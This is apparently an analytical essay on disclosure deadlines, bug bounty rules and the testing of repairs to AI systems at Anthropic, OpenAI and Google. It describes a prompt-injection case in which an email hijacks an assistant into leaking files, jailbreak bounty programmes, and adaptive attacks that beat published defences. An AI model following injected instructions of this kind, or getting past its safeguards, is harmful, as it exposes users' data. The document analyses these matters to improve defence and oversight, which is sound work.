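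In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic asks finders not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they receive written notice. In the same clause, it states its full support for researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. That is a reasonable request, but the policy sets no date when the company's control of the timing ends. Anthropic also offers to confirm its repair strategy "within an established timeline" without saying what the timeline is. It moved these vulnerability reports into its bounty programme in May 2026.

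OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to strict timelines for flaws that OpenAI finds. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but it may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the vendor is unreachable, or if OpenAI judges that the vendor has not acted diligently. Vendors therefore get more flexibility than they do from Anthropic, but they cannot know in advance how long they have before OpenAI may publish.

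In mid-November 2025, OpenAI's bounty rules came closer to setting a deadline. They required finders to keep details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised publication, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Finders gained no right to publish if the team missed that target. It is uncertain whether the 90-day aim still stands. In a policy on CVE identifiers issued on 20 November, OpenAI (2025) asks finders to stay silent while it works on a fix and offers to agree a publication date afterwards, but does not mention 90 days. By June 2026, OpenAI's main page on reporting flaws named no deadline and referred finders back to the bounty rules.

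Anthropic gives other people 30 days to fix a serious flaw but sets no deadline for itself. OpenAI keeps the option to publish flaws in other people's products without their consent, but asks outsiders to wait for permission before publishing flaws in its own. Outsiders therefore have no deadline for judging whether either company's repair is late. The policies also show that both companies understand why a finder might need to publish without consent. They don't show that either company repairs its own products slowly, since a company can change a hosted system within hours.

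Some of the difference arises because finders set deadlines and vendors receive them, so one wouldn't expect a vendor to write its own. But a vendor can leave finders free to publish. Google's *Expanding Transparency* restates the company's terms for reports it receives, under which Google promises a fix in a "sensible timeframe" and asks finders only for reasonable notice before they publish. Google will also automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Because the 30 days run from the fix, this rule doesn't cover reports that Google leaves unfixed.

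A finder can ignore a company's policy for incoming reports and publish anyway, but she may lose her bounty and her safe harbour. Anthropic and OpenAI both require reports to be made without conditions or threats. Project Zero's reports open with a notice that the bug is subject to a disclosure deadline, and it is unclear whether a stranger who sent either company the same notice would keep her safe harbour. Anthropic asks finders to mention any plans to publish, which suggests that politely stating a publication date would be acceptable, though publishing on that date may not be.

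### Parallel discovery and faster attacks

A 90-day wait is fairly safe if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in that time, but Anthropic no longer believes that is the case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company announced its shorter deadlines on 16 November 2026, three days after Project Zero. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that it was seeing more rediscovery and that a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another".

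Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* retells his account, along with a Linux case in which a researcher had agreed with the main distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

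Google has similar evidence on a larger scale. It now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of that increase must reflect the growth in reports overall, so it doesn't mean that each flaw has become 15 times as likely to be found by a second person. Duplicate reports also come only from people who told Google about the flaw. Anand is worried about people who find the same flaw and stay quiet, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

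Keeping reports private is still worthwhile for most flaws, since even a few days of secrecy can be enough to change a hosted system. In an exchange archived by Openwall (2026), a contributor to a security mailing list was tempted to abandon the practice for any flaw found with a language model, treating such flaws as trivially discoverable by others.

The other argument for speed is that AI models can build attacks from patches. Experts used to need days or weeks to compare the old code with the new and turn the difference into an attack. With a language model's help, Anand did it in 30 minutes for a patch to a popular web framework. Anthropic then tested its models on recent patches for the Firefox browser, as The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes. Its strongest model at the time turned 8 of 18 patches into working attacks in about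 twelve hours. It completed the first within an hour of the patch becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the repaired browser. Anthropic sells the models it tested, so it benefits if they look capable, but the result is also unflattering because it implies that they are useful to attackers.

This finding is an argument against delaying disclosure after a fix, which is why Project Zero dropped its 30 extra days. It is less relevant to how long a vendor should have to write the fix. It also hardly applies to hosted AI systems, because the vendor changes its own servers and gives attackers no patch to study. For these systems, the case for a shorter deadline depends almost entirely on parallel discovery.

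### How much risk a shorter wait removes

A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that other people find a flaw independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per day. Each day then multiplies the chance that nobody else has found it by e^(−r), so after T days that chance is e^(−rT). The chance that at least one other person has found it is:

1 − e^(−rT)

If one person a year finds the flaw, r is 1/365. The chance is 22% by day 90 and 8% by day 30, so the shorter deadline removes nearly two thirds of the risk. The table shows the same calculation for faster rates, including the rate at the online shop, where ten other people reported the flaw in six weeks.

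| Rate of other finders | By day 7 | By day 30 | By day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| One a month | 21% | 63% | 95% |
| Ten in six weeks | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |

Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 helps most when r, the rate of discovery, is around seven finders a year. Both deadlines are fairly safe if discovery is very rare, but if it is very common, both are far too long and only a repair in the first few days would help. The model also treats every finder as a risk, although many are honest. If one finder in ten is hostile, attackers find the flaw at a tenth of r.

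The assumption of a constant rate is the weak part. Anand quotes a member of a triage team who sees reports arrive in waves. Someone uses an AI tool to find a flaw, and nearly identical reports follow within days. One would expect this if many people ran the same new model on the same product in the same week. The finders are then not independent, and the first report suggests that others will probably find the same flaw soon.

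Waves of rediscovery can remove the benefit of a 30-day deadline. If half of all flaws attract a crowd of finders within a week and the other half attract nobody for a year, the chance that someone else knows about a given flaw is 50% on day 7, day 30 and day 90. The company then needs a way to protect users within days, such as switching off the affected feature, and the publication deadline matters mainly because it makes the company finish fixing the flaw.

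### What shorter deadlines would cost

If a deadline expires without a fix, publication exposes the flaw to attackers, so a shorter deadline protects users only if vendors fix flaws faster. Of the 46 Project Zero reports from 2026 whose 90 days had run out, vendors had resolved 21 within 60 days and only 15 within 30. At that pace, a 30-day policy would publish about two thirds of these flaws before a fix existed, though vendors would probably work faster than they did under a 90-day limit, which gave them little reason to finish in 30. They would still have to speed up a lot, and Project Zero has given them until 2028 to do so.

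Help Net Security reports that vendors consulted by Project Zero feared a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers. They also warned that they might have to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones from finders who set no deadline, and that some vendors might stop trying. The concern about priorities is sound, and Project Zero had already accepted that some vendors fix bugs with deadlines ahead of more serious ones. It argued that more finders should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank bugs by their effect on users. That only works if vendors have enough staff to meet all the deadlines.

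Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers to fix reported vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or 12%. Some reports were only days old, and maintainers may have judged others not worth fixing. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that maintainers face more reports with the same time and resources. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". AI companies can reduce the load by sending a tested patch with each report, and Anthropic says it includes a candidate patch where it can.

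Anthropic has not always published its findings when a deadline expired. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck found that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and that another 168 would reach it within a month. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days to fix overdue bugs of high or critical severity. IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*, a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic will start publishing those still unfixed on 1 January 2027. The delay may well have spared users some attacks, but it also shows maintainers that the date can move, and they have less reason to meet a deadline if they expect an extension.

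Google Project Zero has argued since 2019 that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack, so an attacker needs skill and time to complete the rest, and the patch tends to arrive soon after publication. The argument was strong in 2019 but is weaker now that a language model can do much of the remaining work. It is weakest for prompt injection, where the text in the report may be the entire attack and anyone can copy it.

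If fixing a flaw in what a model has learned requires retraining, a company may not be able to retrain the model and check that nothing else has broken within 30 days. The outbound policies described above concern software, and none sets a separate deadline for learned flaws. The closest provision is Anthropic's right to adjust its dates for findings of "exceptional remediation complexity". A strict deadline might push a company to add a quick filter that blocks the reported example and announce it as a fix before the deadline.

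Still, a company can meet a deadline by protecting users in some other way before it has retrained the model. Project Zero asks vendors to plan for responses other than patches, and some vendors have begun to disable parts of a program temporarily. The email company could have switched off attachments on the day it confirmed the report and turned them back on when the approval step was ready. Customers would have been annoyed, and the company would have had a strong reason to finish the approval step quickly. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Welsh, the company can use this remedy only by disabling Welsh entirely.

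At the deadline, a finder can also publish only a description of the flaw, its effect and the state of the repair, and withhold the exact text that triggers it. Users could then protect themselves, and outsiders could see that the company was late. But nobody else could check her claim or test the eventual fix, and a capable attacker might still work out the trigger from her description.

### OpenAI's plan for flaws in shared software

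A single deadline works poorly when a flaw affects thousands of products, because many organisations have to act after the original maintainer does. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a process that OpenAI proposed in October 2026 for critical flaws in software that many organisations depend on. OpenAI based it on two months of work to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. A security firm had found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and the company Wiz had independently found the same flaw and a second one.

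The process has five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for variants, meaning new flaws with the same root cause.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, and a security firm might write rules to block attacks.
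3. The group brings in governments. For PHP this included CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Maintainers decide who learns about a flaw before it is made public. They weigh an organisation's role in protecting others, the time it needs and whether it can keep sensitive information safe, and they are supposed to treat comparable organisations alike. They reconsider the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repairs increase the danger to users.

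The plan reflects how a fix reaches the people who need it more realistically than a bare deadline does. But it also tells many people about a flaw before it is public. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. An organisation left out of the early group has no obvious way to challenge that decision, since it will not know about the flaw until later.

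OpenAI's proposal also sets no deadline. In it, OpenAI asks maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should run. The PHP response took about twice as long as the 30 days Anthropic allows for a serious flaw. For a flaw that affects many projects at once, Anthropic says only that it aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need to respond before publication. Under both companies' plans, outsiders can't tell in advance when the most widespread flaws will be made public.

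## What bug bounties pay for and what they leave out

A bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to look for flaws, whereas a disclosure deadline puts pressure on the company. The company offers money for valid reports, and finders accept its rules about testing, evidence and secrecy. The company also decides which reports are valid and how much they are worth. The payment is for information about a flaw, so the company can pay promptly and generously without ever repairing it.

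### How a report earns money

Suppose the company in the email assistant example used the rules of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI (2026) opened this programme on 25 March for abuse and safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Before that, it sent AI problems to a form that paid nothing. The programme covers attacks like the one the researcher found, in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak the user's information. But OpenAI requires such a hijack to work at least 50% of the time. Hers worked in 6 of 40 attempts (15%), so she would earn nothing from this programme.

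A threshold is useful because engineers need only a few minutes to confirm an attack that works half the time, whereas a company that paid for every one-off leak would spend a lot of time on flukes. But 50% is a high bar for an attack that is so easy to repeat. Someone who sent the researcher's message to 100 customers could expect about 15 files back. If he sent each customer five copies, and each copy had an independent 15% chance of working, at least one would work 56% of the time. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count five messages as a single attack that meets the threshold. OpenAI does move reports between its safety and security programmes, so the researcher might still be paid for an ordinary security flaw.

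The programme's other named categories mostly protect OpenAI. They cover leaks of its proprietary information, including information about how its models reason, and ways to evade its account bans and restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and discrete steps would fix them.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* lists some of the conditions a report must also meet. The researcher must use her own test accounts as the victims, and a clear set of steps must be enough to address the problem. OpenAI said it wants to reward bug fixes and cannot pay for "general product improvements". That makes sense for ordinary code, but a flaw in what a model has learned may have no discrete fix. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Welsh probably needs better training in Welsh, which may well count as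 a general product improvement.

Next, the company tries to reproduce the flaw. Under the May 2026 rules for its public bounty, Anthropic doesn't pay for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Paying once is fair, since one repair may fix them all. But a finder with one working example earns nothing extra by looking for variants, which would help engineers see whether they need a class fix.

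Anthropic's rules also describe a class fix still in progress, which is unusual. Claude Code, its coding tool, requires the user's permission before running certain commands, and some vulnerabilities bypass that requirement. Anthropic told finders that it was working on a "more holistic fix" for these and would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix covered them, but it gave no completion date. A finder whose report Anthropic closes this way can't test the fix until it is released, so until then she has to trust that it will cover her example.

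The company then judges how severe the flaw is, which largely determines the payment. Google's AI bounty pays according to the product and the effect of the attack. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. A leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in Google's remaining products. A finder can look up roughly what her flaw is worth and, if Google pays much less, ask which category it used.

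Jailbreaks are harder to rate. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, and it invites reports of such jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model through HackerOne. It scores each one on four questions:

1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
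4. How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been dangerous then. It would get level 0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

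Measuring against existing tools is sensible, but outsiders can check a rating only if Anthropic names the tools it used for comparison. A jailbreak can also score zero on the fourth question if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, which makes the discovery look less severe. This may not reduce the finder's payment, because Anthropic's announcement does not link payments to the scale.

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000, before bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains that OpenAI multiplies the base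 reward by 1.30 if the affected feature is recent, by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, and by a further factor for loyal participants. The published maximum implies that the top loyalty factor is also 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of an attack that takes over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, based on $30,000 before the same three bonuses. These figures are illustrative, and actual rewards can be much smaller. Punto Informatico reports that before the increase, OpenAI paid the security firm Parameter Labs $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

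All three bonuses depend on facts settled by the time the finder submits her report. None pays her to test the repair, although that is her job under CERT/CC's standard process. A retesting bonus would cost little compared with a six-figure reward, and it would give the company an outside check on its repair.

### The main AI programmes

Some bounties pay only for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a wide range of prompts. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for those that extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI (2026) turned a similar scheme into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the reward. Both companies choose participants from those who apply.

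Google's programme is more open. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced it in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* as a dedicated scheme for AI flaws. It covers flaws in which interacting with a generative AI system is an essential part of the problem (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

OpenAI's launch post for its Safety Bug Bounty doesn't list reward amounts, but Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500.

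| Programme | What it pays for | Top payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | After OpenAI authorises it |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's information, evasion of account controls | $7,500, according to Briefly | No terms in the launch post |
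| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | No maximum in the general rules | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement that also covers resolved jailbreaks |
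| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in Fable 5 | No amount in the announcement | No terms in the announcement |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Harmful actions, data leaks, help with phishing, model theft | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Google's general terms ask for reasonable notice |

Microsoft also pays people who report flaws in its Copilot assistants. Its bounty program paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest year, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. That total covers all of Microsoft's products and doesn't show how much was paid for AI flaws.

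### What the money buys

Bounties seem to attract more researchers, though the evidence is weak because payment totals don't show how many came for the money. A year earlier, Microsoft had paid about $17 million to 344 researchers, so the number it paid rose by 63% while the average payment fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Microsoft credits the growing use of AI in security research for the increase, but it also widened its definition of an eligible bug halfway through the year.

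A bounty platform also gives the finder a record of receipt, because it keeps a dated copy of her report. The payment is evidence too, because a company that has paid for a flaw can hardly claim later that it never considered the flaw real. But customers normally see neither the report nor the payment.

The payment doesn't commit a company to a repair date, a test or a public notice. Suppose the email company pays the researcher $5,000 in April, after installing its filter but before building the approval step. She has been treated well and has less reason to keep pressing the company. It has the information it wanted, and it can pay her without publishing an advisory.

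Public bounty totals have the same gap. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* notes that OpenAI rewarded 209 reports between April 2023 and March 2025, or about nine a month. The total doesn't show how many of the flaws OpenAI had fixed or how long the repairs took.

Anthropic may pay $100 when a report prompts it to describe a security risk in its documentation. The product may stay the same, but customers can read about the risk, and anyone can compare the old and new pages.

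### Whether a reward is payment for silence

Under secrecy terms, a company could pay a finder, leave the flaw unfixed and never let her publish. This worry is most serious for the jailbreak programmes. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes both require a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic expects confidentiality from bounty participants whether or not it pays them, so "payment for silence" is not quite the right description. Its public bounty asks every finder to wait for permission to publish. In the jailbreak programmes, participants sign a confidentiality agreement before they have found anything, and someone who spends 100 hours and wins nothing still has to keep quiet.

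Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say that it exists and that they took part. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even a resolved one, or details of the classifiers, the separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish the data participants submit.

These terms could also stop a finder from warning other companies. Anthropic promises in its public bounty rules never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities in other organisations' services. Its jailbreak terms contain no such promise and, read literally, would require a finder to get Anthropic's permission before warning a competitor whose models are also vulnerable. That is a bad rule for jailbreaks in particular, since one technique can work on several companies' models.

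Anthropic says in its public rules that coordinating the timing of disclosure prevents harm to customers and others. The case for secrecy is stronger for biological jailbreaks, because a published technique could help someone obtain dangerous information and might work on other models even after Anthropic had blocked it. That is a good reason to withhold the technique, but a much weaker reason to hide that someone found one, when they reported it and how long the company took to respond.

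In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a set of safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (2025) reports Anthropic researcher Jan Leike's announcement that four people had passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and would share $55,000. People learned that the safeguards had failed without needing instructions for repeating the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI could do something similar for their permanent programmes by publishing each year how many jailbreaks they rewarded and when each was reported and fixed.

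Google goes further, with a plan to automatically publish its highly rewarded reports. It will wait at least seven days after issuing the reward, and finders may stay anonymous and propose edits. The plan excludes special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. Google's announcement does not name the AI programme, so it is unclear whether the plan covers AI flaws. Google hopes other bounty programmes will adopt a similar policy for all rewarded reports.

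### The flood of AI-written reports

A bounty works only if the company can pick out the valid reports, and AI has made this much harder. Someone can ask a language model to find bugs in a program, paste its answer into a form and hope for a reward. The answer may describe code that doesn't exist, but an engineer still has to read it because a false report can look as professional as a true one. Google says the average report it receives is now three times as long as in 2023.

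curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, was an early casualty. By the project's own account, more than 15% of submissions to its bounty used to describe real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. It ended the bounty in January 2026. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes the project's notice, which states that curl no longer pays for reports and won't help researchers get rewards for curl problems from anyone else.

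The cost of triage per valid finding is the time spent on each report divided by the share of reports that are valid. If each report takes three hours, a constructed figure, the cost at 15% is:

3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 hours

At 5% it is:

3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 hours

The valid share can fall this far even if honest finders change nothing. Suppose a team receives 40 reports a week, six of them valid, and has the 120 hours needed to read them all. AI tools then add 80 invalid reports a week, so finding all six valid ones now takes 360 hours. If the team still has only 120 hours and reads reports in random order, it finds two valid ones a week on average. The flaws described in the other four stay unrepaired, and the backlog grows by 80 reports a week.

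Larger organisations have run into the same problem. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products under one of its bounties, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It still accepts reports about the supply chain of those products, meaning the systems and outside components used to build them, and it promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google had already warned in March about a surge of AI-written reports, some describing invented bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Intel ended cash rewards on its bounty platform in September, according to 24tv.ua's Russian-language news report *Пользователи сами виноваты*.

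Duplicate reports add to the load from false ones. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May that its security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people kept finding the same things with the same tools. Many of those reports describe real bugs. A triage team can close a duplicate faster than it can disprove an invented flaw, but it learns little from either.

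AI tools also find new and serious flaws, so banning AI-assisted reports would exclude some of the best ones. A company needs to filter reports by quality, but each filter it might use excludes a different group of honest finders.

### What each remedy would lose

Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can file through its security portal and added a 30-day cooling-off period. Researchers must make a special request to file more. The security firm Bynario then found a serious macOS flaw that let a remote attacker run commands with full control of the machine, but it couldn't report the flaw quickly because it had reached the cap after filing 50 bugs in three weeks. Apple contacted the firm and patched the flaw, which limited the damage, but a less well-known researcher might have waited out the month.

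Quotas hurt productive finders most, because someone who submits junk can open another account, while an established firm has a reputation to protect. A quota that counted only rejected reports would avoid some of this harm. Under that rule, Bynario would have kept its place if most of its 50 reports were good.

A company can also limit a bounty to invited researchers whose work it trusts. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that GitHub now has both a public and a private bounty. An invited group sends fewer worthless reports, but it excludes newcomers. The researcher who found the email flaw may never have reported one before, and in that case an all-private programme would lose her report. GitHub's public bounty leaves newcomers a way to report, though reports sent that way could wait longer.

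Anthropic's jailbreak tests offer some evidence about what open entry adds. Anthropic first recruited 183 people, who spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months attacking its safeguards, and none got past every defence. In its public challenge in February 2025, people spent an estimated 3,700 hours over a few days, and four passed every level. Anthropic had changed the safeguards between the two tests, partly because the earlier version refused too many innocent requests. Those four may therefore have succeeded because the new safeguards were easier to beat, rather than because the crowd was larger.

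Deposits would make junk reports more expensive, but a small deposit could still leave them profitable. Suppose a finder paid $50 with each report and got it back if the report proved valid. Someone who is right 90% of the time would lose a tolerable $5 per report on average. Someone who submits unchecked AI output and is right 2% of the time would lose $49, but if a valid report earns $5,000, they would also win $100 on average. To make their reports unprofitable, the deposit would have to exceed about $102 for a $5,000 reward, or about $612 for a $30,000 reward.

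Deposits that large would keep out students and many finders in poorer countries, however good their reports were. They would also give the company a financial reason to reject reports, unless it passed forfeited deposits to someone else. And a finder who wasn't sure her flaw was in scope might not report it, to avoid risking her deposit.

Requiring a working proof is probably the best of these filters, at least for ordinary software. It excludes nobody for being new, poor or prolific, and engineers can expose an invented bug by running the proof. Anthropic's public bounty requires one. But the rule would exclude valid reports from finders who can see a weakness but can't safely demonstrate it, and from those whose attack on a model works only some of the time. The email researcher could meet the requirement with her record of all 40 attempts, but only if the company accepted a 15% success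 rate.

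## How to tell whether a fix to an AI system works

Companies often require proof that an attack works before paying a bounty, but paying it doesn't oblige them to prove that their repair works. In the email assistant example, the company ran the researcher's message 20 times after the repair and saw no leak. How much confidence that test justifies depends on the kind of repair and on how often the attack worked before.

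### Four kinds of repair

The email company installed a filter, which is often the quickest repair. A filter is a separate program or model that checks text entering or leaving the main model. An input filter blocks messages that resemble known attacks, so it is normally a point fix, and an attacker can try to get past it by rewording. An output filter can cover more because it checks what the assistant is about to do. If it stops every reply that would send a private file to an outside address, it works regardless of how the attack is worded.

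Filters also stop harmless emails, and attacks are so rare that most of the emails even an accurate filter stops are harmless. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of harmless emails. If the assistant reads a million emails a day and 100 of them are attacks, the filter stops 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless emails.

A company can also change the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, for example by telling it never to obey requests found inside emails. This takes minutes and targets the whole class of attacks. But models don't always follow their instructions, so the change may only make the attack succeed less often. It can also make the assistant too cautious. Ordinary emails are full of requests, and an assistant that ignored them all couldn't help a user whose colleague has emailed to ask for last month's invoice.

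Retraining changes the model's weights, usually with many examples of the attack paired with the right response. If it succeeds, the model also resists wordings that weren't in the examples, and the retraining is a class fix. But retraining is slow, and engineers can't read the new weights to see whether the model has learned to resist the attack in general or only the examples. A model trained to refuse one kind of request may also start refusing harmless ones that look similar.

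The approval step that the email company promised is a different kind of repair, one that removes a permission or a route by which data can leave. An attacker's text may still fool the model, but ordinary code won't send the file until the user agrees. This is a class fix for attached files, though the assistant might still copy a file's contents into the body of a reply. The step doesn't block any request outright, but users have to click a button to send a file, and people who click it forty times a day may stop reading what it says. Engineers can check this repair by reading the code to find every place where it sends a file, so they depend much less on repeated trials.

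### How many clean runs are enough

An attack that works only some of the time can fail several times in a row after a useless repair. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack used to work half the time, five attempts in a row would all fail by chance only 3% of the time, so five failures are decent evidence that something has changed. If it used to work 5% of the time, all five would fail 77% of the time even if the company had done nothing.

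A tester can also turn the formula round and ask which success rates a clean test leaves possible. The usual convention is to find the rate at which a completely clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening. This is the 95% upper bound, and it is roughly:

3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table gives the exact figures.

| Clean runs in a row | Chance if the attack works 50% of the time | If it works 15% | If it works 5% | If it works 1% | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
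|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 44% | 77% | 95% | 45% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 4% | 36% | 82% | 14% |
| 60 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 55% | 4.9% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5% | 1.0% |

After the email company's 20 clean runs, the attack could therefore still succeed up to 14% of the time, barely below the 15% the researcher first measured. With 300 clean runs, that bound would fall to 1%. A company can run 300 tests overnight, but a finder with an ordinary account may hit a usage limit first.

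These numbers hold only if the runs are independent. Engineers can set some models to give the same answer to the same input every time, and 300 runs in that setting provide no more evidence than one. The numbers also don't hold if the company repeats a test until the fix passes. If an attack still works 5% of the time, the fix has a 36% chance of passing a 20-run test and a 74% chance of passing at least one of three such tests, so a company that runs three should report all three results.

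A fix that lowers an attack's success rate below 50%, the minimum OpenAI's safety bounty requires, may still not protect anyone, because an attacker can send the same message repeatedly.

### Why the reported example is a poor test

A filter that looked for the exact phrases in the researcher's email would pass 300 runs perfectly and might stop nothing else.

Testing a random sample of rewordings is better, but it measures how well the average rewording works, and an attacker will use the one that works best. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible rewordings, of which one always works and the rest never do. A test of 300 chosen at random would miss the working one 70% of the time. The average success rate is only 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that rewording can use it on every customer.

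In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks against each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Few attackers have that team's skill and computing power, so success rates in practice may be lower. But a company that tests its filter only against old attacks will get the same reassuring result as those developers, even if new attacks could get past the filter.

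Researchers have measured the same problem more precisely in ordinary software, where they can compare a repair with the developers' official fix. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave AI coding agents 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked each patch against an input that triggered the bug, the project's existing tests, and the new tests that the developers had added with the official fix. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the reported crash in 90.2% of cases, but its patches passed the developers' new tests in only 60.7%. The existing tests did little to distinguish good patches from bad, because 94.6% of the patches passed them.

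One of the bugs was in a PHP function that builds a list of values between two limits. It crashed when one limit was a number and the other was an empty list. The developers corrected the faulty check that sorted inputs by type, while an AI-written patch raised an error if either limit wasn't text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but the AI-written one also rejected a number paired with a digit stored as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. A fix to a chatbot has the same fault if it makes the chatbot refuse harmless questions.

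*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with 209 cases and three repair systems. Over 40% of the patches that passed the basic tests failed the developers' new tests. The two studies share two researchers and use the same PHP bug as their example, so the second result isn't fully independent confirmation of the first.

The developers' tests aren't perfect either. Yu and colleagues examined the patches that passed and judged over 70% equivalent to the official fix, while the rest had problems such as needless complexity. A correct patch can also fail. Le and colleagues describe one that their software marked as a failure because the agent had edited the same test file as the developers.

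### 1Password's study of AI-written patches

Companies increasingly use AI models to write software fixes, including fixes to the ordinary code around other AI models. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, tests how well this works on six difficult vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. Each needed changes in several places. One was in Gemini CLI, Google's AI coding tool, where prompt injection could let an attacker run code.

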